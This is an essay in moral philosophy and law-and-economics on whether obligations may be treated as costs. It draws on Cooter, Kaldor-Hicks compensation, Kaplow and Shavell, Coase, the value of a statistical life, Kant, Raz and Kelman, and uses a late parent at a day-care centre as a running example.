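# Economic reasoning and moral obligation: when duties may be weighed by costs and benefits

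## What it means to treat an obligation as a cost

An obligation, or duty, is something a person morally must do, or must not do, whether or not they want to. Economists usually judge a choice differently, by adding up its gains and losses, most often in money, and favouring whatever leaves a surplus. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have long argued about whether a duty can be counted as one more cost, so that a person may break it when the gain is large enough, or pay for breaking it afterwards. The question comes up in accident law, pollution taxes and carbon offsets, but a much smaller case is enough to introduce it.

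A day-care centre closes at six. A father with work to finish arrives at half past, and a teacher who had planned to go home stays with his child. Late parents became a standard example in this debate through Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price*, a field study of day-care centres. There are three quite different ways to describe what the father did.

### Price, sanction and duty

If the centre charges a dollar for each late minute, the father has bought half an hour of childcare for thirty dollars, and he has no more reason to apologise than a customer who orders a second coffee. His thirty dollars is a price, meaning a payment that buys permission to do something.

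Now suppose the centre's rules forbid late collection and the manager fines him thirty dollars for breaking them. The amount is the same, but it is now a penalty for doing something that remains forbidden after he has paid. If he pays every Friday and thinks he owes the centre nothing more, he has misunderstood the rule, which still requires him to collect on time.

The teacher hardly appears in either description. But the father had agreed to come by six, she had counted on it, and he used her evening. On this view, he owed it to her to be on time. Philosophers call this a directed duty, which May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, defines as a duty owed to a party "who would be wronged if the duty were violated". De Kenessey (2019) gives the example of stamping on another person's carefully built sand castle, which is a wrong act and also wrongs the builder.

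Who is owed the obligation matters in practice. An interview in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, uses the example of a promise from Jay-Z to Beyoncé. If Jay-Z breaks it, he must apologise and make amends to her, and only she can forgive him. Similarly, the day-care manager can waive the fine, because it belongs to the centre, but she cannot forgive the father on the teacher's behalf.

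Prices and sanctions are easy to confuse because both can be the same sum of money. The legal scholar Robert Cooter tried to distinguish them in a 1984 law review article. According to the summary in the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a 1985 round-up of new research, Cooter thought that lawyers and economists each missed half of the picture. Lawyers saw the law as a set of commands backed by threats, and economists saw it as a set of official prices for harmful behaviour. Cooter distinguished prices from sanctions by how the cost rises. With a price, the cost increases gradually as people do more, while a sanction imposes the full penalty as soon as they cross the legal line. Few people are so close to that line that a slightly bigger fine would change what they do, so their behaviour depends more on where lawmakers put the line than on the size of the penalty. But a small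 rise in a price will change the decisions of many people who were already weighing up whether to act.

Cooter also distinguished prices from sanctions by what raises the payment. A price depends on the harm, regardless of the payer's state of mind, whereas a sanction usually rises with intent. *Prices and Sanctions?*, a short explainer of Cooter's theory, adds that a sanction also tends to rise with repetition. Judges seldom charge more for a repeated parking offence, so a parking fine works like a price, but they readily raise the penalty for a repeat drunk driver. The same test applies to the day-care centre, whatever its invoice calls the charge. If the father pays a dollar a minute whether he was stuck behind a road accident or stayed for another drink, the centre is selling time. If the manager lets him off for the accident but threatens to expel his child the fifth time he stays for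 a drink, she is enforcing a rule.

Not everyone distinguishes an obligation from a cost. Liberty's *Draft Evasion* quotes the economist Steven Landsburg, who wrote in the Wall Street Journal that speeding is bad when the threat to other drivers costs more than the fine the driver would willingly pay, and good otherwise. The article objects that criminal penalties are not a price list. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to agree. EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart* explains that he separated being obliged from being under an obligation. An armed robber obliges people to hand over their money, but nobody thinks they have a duty to do it. A rule that imposes an obligation sets a standard of conduct, and breaching that standard is what justifies the penalty. For Hart, then, the fine depends on the rule, whereas Landsburg's account has no such rule, only a comparison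 between the cost of the threat and what the driver would pay.

### The parts of economic reasoning

Landsburg's remark is an example of economic reasoning, which means deciding by comparing costs and benefits on a common scale, usually money, and accepting any trade that leaves a net gain. It helps to separate the parts of this reasoning, because people who object to it often object to only one of them.

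Economists weigh costs and benefits at the margin, asking whether to do a little more or a little less rather than whether to do a thing at all. Suppose the first ten minutes the father stays late at his desk are worth $20 to him, the next ten $12 and the last ten $6. If lateness costs him $10 for every ten minutes, he should stay twenty minutes late.

Without a fee, the father would stay the full thirty minutes, because even the last ten are worth something to him. But they also impose a cost on the teacher, who had no say. A cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision is an externality. If ten minutes of her evening are worth $10 to her, a fee of $10 for every ten minutes makes him stop when his gain no longer covers her loss. Cooter gave official prices this purpose. The fee has the same effect whether the teacher or the centre keeps the money.

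Nineteenth-century utilitarians hoped to measure happiness much as one measures weight, and to add one person's to another's. Most economists later gave this up because, as Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, nobody found a way to do it. Nobody can test the claim that Adam likes one thing five times as much as another, let alone compare his pleasure with Eve's. Economists came to use money as the common scale, as with her $10 loss, because an observer can count it, compare it and add it up.

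Economists place a thing on that scale by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to have it and still be no worse off than without it. The teacher might pay $8 to leave on time but want $12 to stay late. Feldman sets out both measures, which economists call compensating and equivalent variation, and notes that they generally differ. The natural choice between them depends on whether the teacher starts the evening with a right to go home at six. If she does, the father has to pay her at least $12 to be late, and if she doesn't, she can offer him at most $8 to come on time. So someone has to decide what he owes her before the costs and benefits can be compared.

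Another objection, made in Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?*, is that economists have no grounds for assuming that a $100 cost to one person exactly cancels a $100 benefit to another. This seems right as far as it goes. A low-paid teacher cannot offer much for anything, so her small bid may reflect her salary more than how much her evening matters to her.

Cost-benefit analysis applies the same method to public policy. The analyst adds up what the people affected would pay for a policy's gains, subtracts what they would pay to avoid its losses, and approves the policy if the result is positive. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issues guidance on this method in Circular A-4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the office rewrote the 2003 guidance in 2023, then withdrew the new version and restored the old one in February 2025.

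### Compensation that nobody pays

Nearly every policy leaves somebody worse off. Compensation, in the ordinary sense, is a benefit given to the person harmed to make up for the harm. If the winners from a change actually compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, economists call the change a Pareto improvement, and it is hard to see why anyone would oppose it.

Such changes are rare. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that is easier to pass, which Feldman lays out. Under this test, called potential compensation, a change is good if the winners could pay the losers and still gain, even if they never pay. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. Kaldor wrote that whether the landlords should actually receive anything was "a political question", not one for an economist as such.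 Hicks did not recommend paying in every case either, but he urged reformers to be more explicit about what compensation would be appropriate.

Suppose the day-care centre permanently moves its closing time to half past six and leaves salaries as they are. Twenty families would each pay up to $6 a week for the extra half hour. Three teachers would each need $25 a week to be no worse off.

| | Weekly gain or loss if nobody pays | Weekly gain or loss if the families pay the teachers |
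|---|---|---|
| Each of 20 families | +$6.00 | +$2.25 |
| Each of 3 teachers | −$25.00 | $0 |
| Everyone together | +$45.00 | +$45.00 |

The families gain $120 and the teachers lose $75, so the change passes with a net gain of $45. It passes in both columns because the test depends only on the bottom row. In the first column, each teacher loses $25 a week and receives nothing.

The compensation usually goes unpaid. The textbook chapter *Efficiency* gives this possibility as the test's drawback, and another, *Ethical And Social Issues in CBA*, concedes that governments seldom pay. Kaldor's division of labour makes sense for an economist advising a minister, who can establish that there is something to share and leave the sharing to politicians. It suits the families less well, because they are taking the half hour themselves. If they owed the teachers a six o'clock finish, the $45 does not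 obviously answer the teachers' complaint.

The test also has a technical fault. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that it can approve a change and then approve undoing it. This can happen when a change increases the total amount of one good and reduces another. The winners could compensate the losers, but once the change has happened, the people who would gain from reversing it could also compensate the others. Scitovsky called this an "absurd result" and proposed that a change should count as better only if the reverse move fails the test. Feldman points out that the contradiction disappears if relative prices stay the same, which is the standard assumption in cost-benefit studies. That assumption is reasonable for a change in a day-care centre's opening hours, but harder to justify for a reform as large as the repeal of the Corn Laws.

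### Three questions the debate runs together

*Ethical And Social Issues in CBA* uses a scene from the 1999 film *Fight Club* in which a car company's recall coordinator explains how the company decides whether to recall a car. The company multiplies the number of cars on the road by the probable rate of a lethal fault and the average out-of-court settlement. If the result is less than the cost of a recall, it doesn't recall the cars. With 100,000 cars, one failure in 10,000 and settlements of $2 million, the company expects to pay $20 million, so it would not carry out a recall that cost $30 million.

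Most people find this repellent, but they may be objecting to different things. They may think that nobody should calculate in such a case, that no saving of this size could justify leaving people in those cars, or that a cheque does not settle the matter with the families of the dead. These objections raise the separate questions of whether a person should calculate when deciding, whether a large enough benefit can justify breaking a duty, and whether payment settles what the person owes afterwards.

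A person can believe that only results matter and still think it better not to calculate them before acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes this view as two-level consequentialism. Consequentialists think that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Two-level consequentialists add that people who try to work out which act that is will get it wrong too often, so they do better to follow simple moral rules most of the time. A father who holds this view will be at the gate at six without weighing the costs and benefits, though he thinks that in principle they determine what is right.

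Whether a benefit can justify breaking an obligation is a question about the act itself, however the person came to choose it. Standard consequentialists think it can. As the Stanford entry notes, their view can permit or require killing, lying or breaking a promise for slightly more good than any alternative would bring. Many deontologists, who believe in duties that do not depend on results in this way, think a benefit cannot justify the breach, or that it must be larger. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) report in *Deontological ethics* that many of them think a person should sometimes keep a promise even when breaking it would do more good. Deontology can still leave plenty to calculate. W. D. Ross recognised separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but held that where none of these was at stake, people must do the most good they can.

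A breach can be justified and still leave something owed. Suppose the father was late because he stopped to pull someone out of a crashed car. Almost everybody will agree that he was right to stop, but many will also think he still owes the teacher an explanation and perhaps something for her lost half hour. Conversely, a thief who returns the money with interest may leave the victim with nothing more to claim, but returning it does not make the theft any more justified.

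Writers hold three main views, and a fourth cuts across them. Some hold that every duty, like any other rule, must be justified by its costs and benefits. Others hold that duties limit what anyone may weigh, at least until the cost of keeping them becomes very high. A third group holds that putting a price on a duty changes it and often weakens it, so that a father who pays for his lateness no longer has the same obligation. The fourth view sorts cases by kind, with some harms open to pricing and others not. Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) gave lawyers a framework for this sorting, and Cooter offered a rule that depends on what officials can measure.

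## The case for weighing duties by costs and benefits

People who think every duty must be weighed by its costs and benefits usually argue that a duty matters only because people's lives go better when others keep it. This view is called welfarism. A welfarist thinks that how good a situation is depends only on how well off the people in it are. He doesn't have to be a utilitarian, who simply adds up everyone's well-being. He may think that a gain to a poor person matters more than an equal gain to a rich one. But he cannot accept a reason for acting that has nothing to do with anyone's well-being. If keeping a promise would leave everyone worse off, including the person who received it, he sees no reason to keep it.

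Welfarists also argue that people bear the costs of regulation. *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Posner and Sunstein, 2017) gives the example of a rule that protects the ozone layer but takes cheap and effective asthma inhalers off the market. When the government makes a factory install scrubbers in its smokestacks, the factory's workers, customers and shareholders end up paying for them. They still pay if officials treat clean air as a duty and refuse to consider the cost.

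### A proof that fairness can leave everyone worse off

In 2001 the Harvard legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell published a proof meant to show that anyone who gives weight to something besides well-being must sometimes reject the Pareto principle. In their version, the principle holds that if every person is better off in one situation than in another, the first situation is better. Very few people want to deny this.

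A welfarist ranks situations by a function W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ) that depends only on people's well-being, where each u is one person's well-being. Kaplow and Shavell use "fairness" for any principle that gives weight to any other factor. Examples are corrective justice, which requires wrongdoers to compensate their victims, and the principle that the punishment should fit the crime.

The easiest case is one in which everybody is in the same position. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, consider drivers who are all equally likely to cause an accident or to suffer one. Suppose there is one accident a year for every hundred drivers. Under corrective justice, each accident leads to a lawsuit, which costs $4,000. Under the alternative, the careless driver pays a fine into a public fund, the fund pays the victim what a court would have awarded, and the paperwork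 costs $500. If drivers take the same care either way, the lawsuits cost the average driver $40 a year and the fund costs $5. Since all the drivers face the same risks, corrective justice makes each of them $35 a year worse off on average.

Real people are not so alike, but Kaplow and Shavell think the case in which everyone is in the same position still matters. People applying the Golden Rule imagine changing places with others, and people behind the "veil of ignorance" choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Both devices deliberately put everyone in the same position, so a principle that fails in that case also fails a test that many moral philosophers have adopted.

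The general proof drops the assumption that people are alike. It compares three legal systems, with invented figures here for the well-being of one injurer and one victim:

| | Fair | Unfair | Unfair-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the injurer compensate the victim? | Yes | No | No |
| Injurer's well-being | 60 | 60 | 60.01 |
| Victim's well-being | 80 | 80 | 80.01 |

In Unfair, the injurer pays a fine instead of damages and social insurance compensates the victim, so both are exactly as well off as in Fair. A legislator who gives corrective justice any weight of its own must prefer Fair, because the two systems differ in nothing else. Unfair-II is the same as Unfair but has slightly lower administrative costs, which leaves each person perhaps a penny better off. If the legislator values corrective justice at more than that penny, she will still prefer Fair, even though it leaves both people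 worse off than Unfair-II.

She may answer that a penny is a small price for justice. That is true, and the proof doesn't show that the losses are ever large or common. But Kaplow and Shavell argue that she can no longer defend her choice as being for the victim's sake, since the victim would be better off without it.

The proof assumes continuity. *Welfarism and Continuity in Ethical Theory* quotes the economist John Roemer's informal definition, that a moral ranking has no "jumps", so situations that are almost the same for everybody are almost equally good. The legislator relies on continuity when she moves from Unfair to Unfair-II. She preferred Fair to Unfair by some definite amount, and a penny is too small to close the gap.

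The law professor Howard Chang objected to the proof's requirement of continuity. In Chang (2000), *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, he proposes giving the Pareto principle absolute priority and letting fairness decide everything else. On his view Fair ranks above Unfair, but once everyone gains a penny, Unfair-II ranks above Fair. His ranking is therefore not continuous, and he sees nothing wrong with that. He points out that continuity would also rule out some theories that are purely about welfare, such as one that ranks societies by how well the worst-off person does and looks at the second-worst-off person only to break a tie. That ranking isn't continuous either, because a tiny gain to the worst-off person can outweigh any loss to people who are better off.

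Kaplow and Shavell replied that Chang's legislator doesn't really care about fairness, because she would choose any system, however unfair, if it saved each person a billionth of a cent. Chang answers in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000) that the legislator would do this only when everybody gains, and in that case everybody would agree to give up the right to fair treatment. If even one person would lose, fairness still protects them.

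Kaplow and Shavell also disagree with Chang about whether the choice between two options can depend on a third that nobody will choose. Kaplow and Shavell think this is absurd. Chang thinks rights work this way, because whether a person benefits from giving up a right depends on what will happen if they keep it.

Chang seems to have the stronger argument about duties that one person owes to another. Suppose the father from the day-care centre offers the teacher $50 to stay until half past six, and she would rather have the money than the evening. She can release him from his duty to be on time, and hardly anybody who believes in such duties thinks she must refuse. So when everyone would be better off without the duty, the person who could insist on it would usually be happy to waive it. The proof has more force against duties that nobody can waive. If lighter sentences would leave everyone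 better off, including the victims of crime, someone who demands the full punishment must justify it by something other than a benefit to any of them.

Chang and the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden later raised a more technical objection. Without further assumptions, they said, the proof allows two societies to weigh well-being differently for reasons that have nothing to do with well-being. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, agreed but thought it didn't matter, because people who believe that the punishment should fit the crime want it to fit in their own society, and the proof covers that case.

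Accepting the whole proof does not commit someone to cost-benefit analysis, because the Pareto principle cannot rank policies that help some people and harm others. A welfarist needs another way to decide whether one person's gain is worth another person's loss.

### Coase's cattle

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that preventing harm to one person can mean harming another, so we have to choose between them. Most people would say that a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops has harmed the farmer and owes him something. Coase thought this description hides the choice, because keeping the cattle out harms the rancher, who produces less meat. Similarly, if a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, stopping the machines harms the confectioner. Coase wrote that "the problem is to avoid the more serious harm."

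He worked through the cattle in numbers, with crops selling at $1 a ton:

| Steers in the herd | Crops lost each year | Loss caused by the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

Suppose the first two steers are well worth keeping and a third would earn the rancher $2 after his other costs. If the law makes him pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3 and earns $2, so he stops at two. If the law doesn't make him pay, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of the third steer, and the rancher will accept anything over $2. They might settle on $2.50, and the rancher again stops at two. If the third steer earned $4 instead, he would keep it under either law. The law affects how much money each man ends up with, but not how many cattle the rancher keeps.

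According to the economist Sebastian Galiani in *AI at Your Side*, this result requires that the two men can talk, that a court has clearly assigned the right, and that making and enforcing a deal costs nothing. Suppose a lawyer charges $1.50 to draw up the agreement. Removing the third steer saves the farmer $3 and costs the rancher $2, so the deal would leave only $1 to share, which is less than the lawyer's fee. If the rancher doesn't have to pay for damage, the third steer stays and the two men together are $1 worse off than they would be without it, so in this case it would have been better to make him pay.

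But sometimes it is a mistake to make the rancher pay. In another of Coase's examples, a farmer spends $10 a year growing a crop worth $12, and the herd next door expands until it destroys $3 worth of the crop. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, the farmer sells the remaining crop for $9, collects $3 in compensation and still clears $2, so he keeps farming even though he now spends $10 to produce $9 worth of food. The rancher could pay him between $2 and $3 to leave the field empty, but the deal would again be worth only $1, less than the $1.50 a lawyer would charge to arrange it. If the rancher did not have to pay for the damage, the farmer would lose $1 a year and give up the field of his own accord.

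So when bargaining is expensive, the law determines how many cattle are kept and whether the field is ploughed. A welfarist will conclude that the law should give the right to whichever side's having it leads to the better outcome, and that knowing whose cattle trampled whose crops isn't enough to identify that side.

Coase's point that preventing harm to one side harms the other is convincing in his cases of the rancher and the confectioner, where both sides are doing something lawful and useful. It is much less convincing for a mugger, who is also worse off if the police stop him. Most people wouldn't weigh his loss against the victim's, and Coase, who was writing about businesses, didn't claim that they should. He also accepted that bargaining can't start until the law has settled who is liable, so the farmer and the rancher need rights before they can trade them. A welfarist thinks the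 law should assign those rights according to their results. Someone who thinks the farmer already had a right to his crops will not be persuaded by a calculation of costs and benefits.

### The price of a small risk

Weighing seems most offensive when the harm is death, and governments do it all the time. They use a figure called the value of a statistical life. It comes from what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, divided by the size of the reduction:

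value of a statistical life = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in the risk of death

If a person will pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, the value of a statistical life is $100 ÷ (1/100,000), or $10 million. If 100,000 people each faced that risk and would each pay $100 to avoid it, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The figure only describes how people treat small risks. Nobody in the group has agreed to die for $10 million, and most people would refuse.

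Economists mostly estimate the value of a statistical life from the extra pay workers want for riskier jobs. If workers want an extra $500 a year to take a job with an extra 1 in 20,000 chance of being killed, that comes to $10 million per life. Some economists use surveys instead, but Posner and Sunstein note that this method is more controversial.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for studies with 2025 as the base year. The department has raised the figure from $9.1 million for 2012 to account for inflation and income growth. By this measure, a $30 million crash barrier that will save three lives is worth building, because the benefit is $42.6 million. If it will save only two, the benefit is $28.4 million and the money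 should go elsewhere.

American agencies have recently disagreed about how much to value a child's life. In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, began to value the life of anyone under eighteen at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million. According to PolicyRisk's *CPSC returns to single VSL for all ages*, the commission dropped the higher figure on 24 February 2026. A cot safety rule that cost $20 million and saved one baby would have passed a cost-benefit test in 2025 but would fail now.

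A welfarist can defend these figures by pointing out that any safety rule puts a value on life, even if no one writes it down. Officials who reject the $30 million barrier have decided that the lives it would save are not worth $30 million. If they never calculate the value they are using, they may spend $100 million to save one life on a railway and refuse to spend $2 million to save one on a road.

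The car company in *Fight Club* decided against a $30 million recall, counting only its own costs. If each of the ten lethal faults it expected killed one person, the deaths would count for $142 million at $14.2 million each, so a proper cost-benefit analysis would have favored the recall. The film is therefore a poor example of what cost-benefit analysis recommends, though this doesn't answer people who think the company should not have been calculating at all.

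### Putting a price on conscience

Kaplow and Shavell think welfarists should take people's sense of fairness into account. Unfair treatment upsets some people, and their distress is a loss of well-being like any other. Fair rules can also be a good guide to which policies will help people, and teaching those rules makes people less inclined to take advantage of each other.

Posner and Sunstein argue that if people suffer when a policy violates their moral commitments, regulators should find out how much those people would pay to prevent the violation and include that amount in the cost-benefit analysis. Their example is John, who cares about his health and comfort but also about dolphins. John suffers when dolphins suffer, and Posner and Sunstein treat his willingness to pay as the best available measure of how much he suffers.

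American officials have already done something like this. In one study, people outside prison were willing to pay over $300,000 to prevent a single case of prison rape, and regulators cited the figure as a reason to think that a rule against it was worth its cost. Regulators considering better access to buildings for wheelchair users noted that the benefits would exceed the costs if the average non-disabled American would pay even a very small amount for it.

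The best argument for weighing duties by costs and benefits is that, unless a duty is given a value, it sets no limit on how much should be spent to fulfill it. Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to make companies disclose whether they use "conflict minerals", whose sale helps to finance mass atrocities. The commission estimated that its rule would cost industry about $5 billion and accepted that cost. Posner and Sunstein ask what it should have done if a slightly more effective rule had cost $50 billion, or $500 billion. Nearly everyone would refuse at some point, and Posner and Sunstein think that critics who say moral gains have no price have never explained where that point is.

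Posner and Sunstein say that John's feelings are not the main reason to protect dolphins, and that his payment comes on top of whatever the dolphins themselves are worth. Suppose Ruth feels nothing for dolphins, but believes on principle that their suffering is bad and would pay $20 to prevent it. John would also pay $20, because the thought of their suffering upsets him. Posner and Sunstein accept that their approach would count John's $20 and ignore Ruth's, since Ruth loses no well-being if the dolphins die. They suspect that most people are more like John, but it is still strange to leave out Ruth, who is acting purely from duty.

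The Dutch economist Paul Koster has a related complaint. Koster (2023), in *Counting what counts*, sets out the sum that this approach produces:

surplus = consumer benefits − producer costs − external costs − moral external costs

The last term is what other people would pay to stop behaviour they think is wrong. Koster describes a producer who ignores the rules to save money, harms nobody outside the firm and almost never gets caught. On the usual measure, he has increased the surplus. The new term affects the total only if other people mind what he did. If they don't, his saving still counts as a pure gain to society, however clear his obligation was. Koster would rather give less weight to money the producer makes by breaking an obligation.

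### Whose money counts

The most common objection to weighing duties by costs and benefits is that it favours rich people, because they can pay more. Suppose a city has to put a waste plant in one of two neighbourhoods, each with 1,000 households, and the smell would be the same in either. Families in the first earn $200,000 a year and would pay $500 each to keep the plant away. Families in the second earn $20,000 and would pay $50. Cost-benefit analysis would value the harm at $500,000 in the rich neighbourhood and $50,000 in the poor one, so the plant would go to the poor one.

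Economists can reply by adjusting the calculations. Koster describes versions of cost-benefit analysis that multiply gains and losses by ethical weights before adding them up. If a dollar matters ten times as much to a family with a tenth of the income, the poor neighbourhood's $50 counts as $500, and the two sites are equal. A government can also assign every life the same value, as the Department of Transportation does with its figure of $14.2 million, so that a safer road is worth as much in a poor town as in a rich one.

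Another reply is that ignoring what poor people would pay can hurt them. Suppose a new water standard removes a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and adds $100 to every household's bill. A poor family that would have paid only $40 for the extra safety is $60 worse off, because it has to give up other things it needed more. Posner and Sunstein cite a study which found that drinking-water standards may cost poor people more than the standards are worth to them. But this argument holds only when poor people pay the bill. If the polluter pays, the family simply gets cleaner water, and the small amount it would have paid is no reason to refuse it. The argument doesn't apply to the families near the waste plant either, since they aren't being asked to pay for anything.

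I think the objection is right about cost-benefit analysis as most governments practise it, but does much less damage to welfarism. A welfarist can say that the poor family's loss is greater and give it more weight. But then someone has to choose the weights, and asking people what they would pay won't reveal them. The problem is harder to fix for moral commitments. Posner and Sunstein admit that tight budgets will make some people's payments small, so a rich woman's horror at whaling will count for more than a poor woman's, even if they feel the same.

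### Preferences that should not count

The other objection is about what people want. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whom most people in a country dislike so much that just knowing they are there is unpleasant. If enough people feel that way, adding up everyone's well-being may favour removing the minority. The economist Amartya Sen compared two ways of making a poor man better off. In one, the government taxes a rich man and gives the poor man the money. In the other, it lets the poor man torture the rich man, which the poor man enjoys. If each man's well-being is the same either way, a welfarist has to say the two outcomes are equally good.

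R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that such cases are fantasies. He said that no real Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough for his satisfaction to outweigh their suffering, and that ordinary moral feelings are not a reliable guide to cases that never happen. Chang answers that the feelings don't need to be intense if enough people have them. Suppose expulsion hurts each victim 10,000 times as much as it pleases each bigot. If everyone in a country of 50 million is a bigot except a minority of 4,000, there are about 12,500 bigots for every victim, and their total pleasure exceeds the victims' suffering. Giving bigoted pleasures less weight doesn't solve the problem, because the pleasure of a large enough majority would still outweigh the suffering.

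Chang reports two further replies from Kaplow and Shavell. They expect that, in practice, the harm to other people will outweigh the sadist's pleasure, and they think refusing to indulge such preferences may change them over time. Both may well be true, but most people think expelling the minority would be wrong even if the majority were certain never to change its mind.

The other option is to leave the bad preferences out. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, proposed counting only what people want for themselves. Kaplow and Shavell point out that this would also exclude love for one's children and concern for strangers in distress. Excluding only the nasty preferences requires someone to decide which ones are nasty. Posner and Sunstein let the law decide, so regulators would ignore a wish for racial segregation, however much people would pay for it, because it conflicts with the Constitution.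 This is a sensible rule for an official, but the Constitution forbids segregation because of what citizens owe one another. Under this rule, that duty determines which preferences count before anyone adds them up.

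## The case for duties as limits on weighing

An official who ignores a wish for racial segregation leaves it out of the calculation rather than giving it a low value. Many philosophers think ordinary duties work the same way. On their view, a duty to another person is a reason to exclude certain considerations from the weighing, so it is a mistake to ask how much the duty weighs.

### Dignity and price

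In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by something else of equal value, while something with dignity is "above all price" and has no equivalent. Kant thought that skill and hard work have a market price, but that keeping a promise out of principle does not. He thought people have dignity because they can reason and choose their own ends, and so nobody may treat them merely as a means to someone else's ends. On this view, the teacher at the day-care centre may sell the father half an hour of her evening, but he may not decide for her that thirty dollars is enough.

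Economists tend to interpret this as a claim that human life has infinite value. Oxford University Press' *Cost-benefit analysis*, a short textbook supplement, points out that if one life already has infinite value, it is hard to explain why saving two is better. The law professor Gregory Keating answers in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that for Kant, no price can express what a person is worth, however high. Someone who accepts this view can still send the lifeboat to five people before one, because each of the five has a claim to rescue.

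Critics sometimes go too far by using Kant's contrast between price and dignity to object to any figure for the value of a life. Hansson (2010) explains in *Cost–Benefit Analysis* that the figure is not a price, because nobody can buy the right to kill someone by paying it. Hansson is more troubled by the assumption that an advantage to one person can fully make up for a disadvantage to another. One person's gain can be larger than another's loss without cancelling it, because the loser still bears the loss.

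### Reasons that exclude other reasons

Kant's contrast does not explain how a person with a duty should make decisions. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz addressed this in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). Most reasons count for or against doing something, but Raz argued that some reasons are about other reasons. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, even good ones.

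One of his examples is Colin, who promises his wife to make decisions about their son's education only in the boy's interests. An expensive school might suit the boy best, but the fees would stop Colin from leaving his job to write a book. Normally his wish to write the book would be a good reason to choose a cheaper school, but because of his promise, he should not act on it.

Suppose the father from the day-care centre can earn $40 by working late. If his promise to the teacher were just a heavy consideration, worth $50 to him, he would leave on time today but stay late on a day when his employer offered $60. On Raz's account he leaves on time in both cases, because the promise excludes extra pay as a reason for being late. It doesn't exclude emergencies such as the crashed car, because a promise to be punctual isn't a promise to drive past an accident. So a duty that gives way easily to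 an emergency may never give way to extra pay.

Ignoring a good reason can make sense, though it may seem odd. The teacher gets very little from a promise that the father reconsiders every afternoon, because she can only guess how much his work will be worth to him that day. Two-level consequentialists can accept this, since they also think people do better by following rules without calculating. They disagree with Raz about cases where breaking a promise really would do more good and the person knows it.

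### Kelman's three conclusions

Steven Kelman's *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a 1981 critique in the magazine Regulation, describes a case in which two friends are on an Arctic expedition and one falls ill. As he is dying in the snow, the other promises to come back in ten years and light a candle on the spot. The survivor tells nobody about the promise. Ten years later the trip is inconvenient, nobody will know if he stays at home, and the circumstances are so unusual that breaking this promise won't make him careless about other promises. Kelman thinks a utilitarian has to say that going would be wrong, because the costs outweigh the benefits.

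An economist might add the man's satisfaction at keeping his word, much as Posner and Sunstein would count John's distress about dolphins. Kelman calls this circular, because the calculation is supposed to establish whether going is right, so it can't begin by counting the pleasure of doing right. This is a little too quick, since an economist can count a feeling without agreeing that it is justified. Kelman's other objection is harder to answer. If guilt goes into the sum, whether a lie is wrong may depend on whether the liar would feel guilty about it.

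Kelman's first conclusion was that a decision about environmental, safety or health regulation may be right even though its benefits do not outweigh its costs. Nobody does a cost-benefit analysis of free speech or trial by jury. He thought that duties and rights hold unless they conflict with one another, so they are not absolute, and that people have to deliberate when conflicts arise. Making people happier is one of the duties, so costs and benefits still matter, but he thought they may become irrelevant "within wide ranges" when an important right is at stake.

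*Regulation* printed four replies in its next issue. In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, James DeLong complained that people who assert a right seldom ask who has the matching duty and what it will cost them. Kelman had written of the right of asthmatics not to be sacrificed for somewhat higher living standards. DeLong asked what happens when protecting that right eliminates other people's jobs. Cleaner air might allow one asthmatic to stay in a city and eliminate 1,000 jobs, or it might allow 1,000 asthmatics to stay and eliminate one job. Asking whether air or work has more "moral importance" does not distinguish these cases. This is a strong reply. Kelman could say that both groups have claims and that numbers help to settle the conflict, but he never explains how wide his "wide ranges" are.

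Three economists at the Federal Trade Commission, Butters, Calfee and Ippolito, objected that most of Kelman's examples are private decisions, while cost-benefit analysis is for governments that must balance the welfare of many citizens. That is true of the candle, but not of his example in which a police chief secretly frames an innocent man because the conviction will deter thieves. The economist Robert Solow replied that cost-benefit analysis was never meant to justify such things, and that textbooks allow ethical principles to override its results. But this comes close to granting Kelman's first conclusion. In his rejoinder, in Regulation's *The Morality of Cost-Benefit*, Kelman quoted President Reagan's new executive order, which required agencies to choose their objectives "to maximize the net benefits to society" and did not mention principles that take priority.

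Kelman's second conclusion was that there are good reasons not to put dollar values on things that nobody buys and sells. Economists who estimate the value of life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs rely on workers who have few other choices or who like risk, so the figure is likely to be too low for everyone else. People may also want their government to behave better than they do. Someone who drives too fast may still want strict safety laws, and someone with racial prejudices may support a law against discrimination. Kelman also feared that pricing a thing makes people value it less. Butters, Calfee and Ippolito asked how anyone can discover what people want from their government if their own choices are no guide. They suspected that officials and lobbyists would decide what people want.

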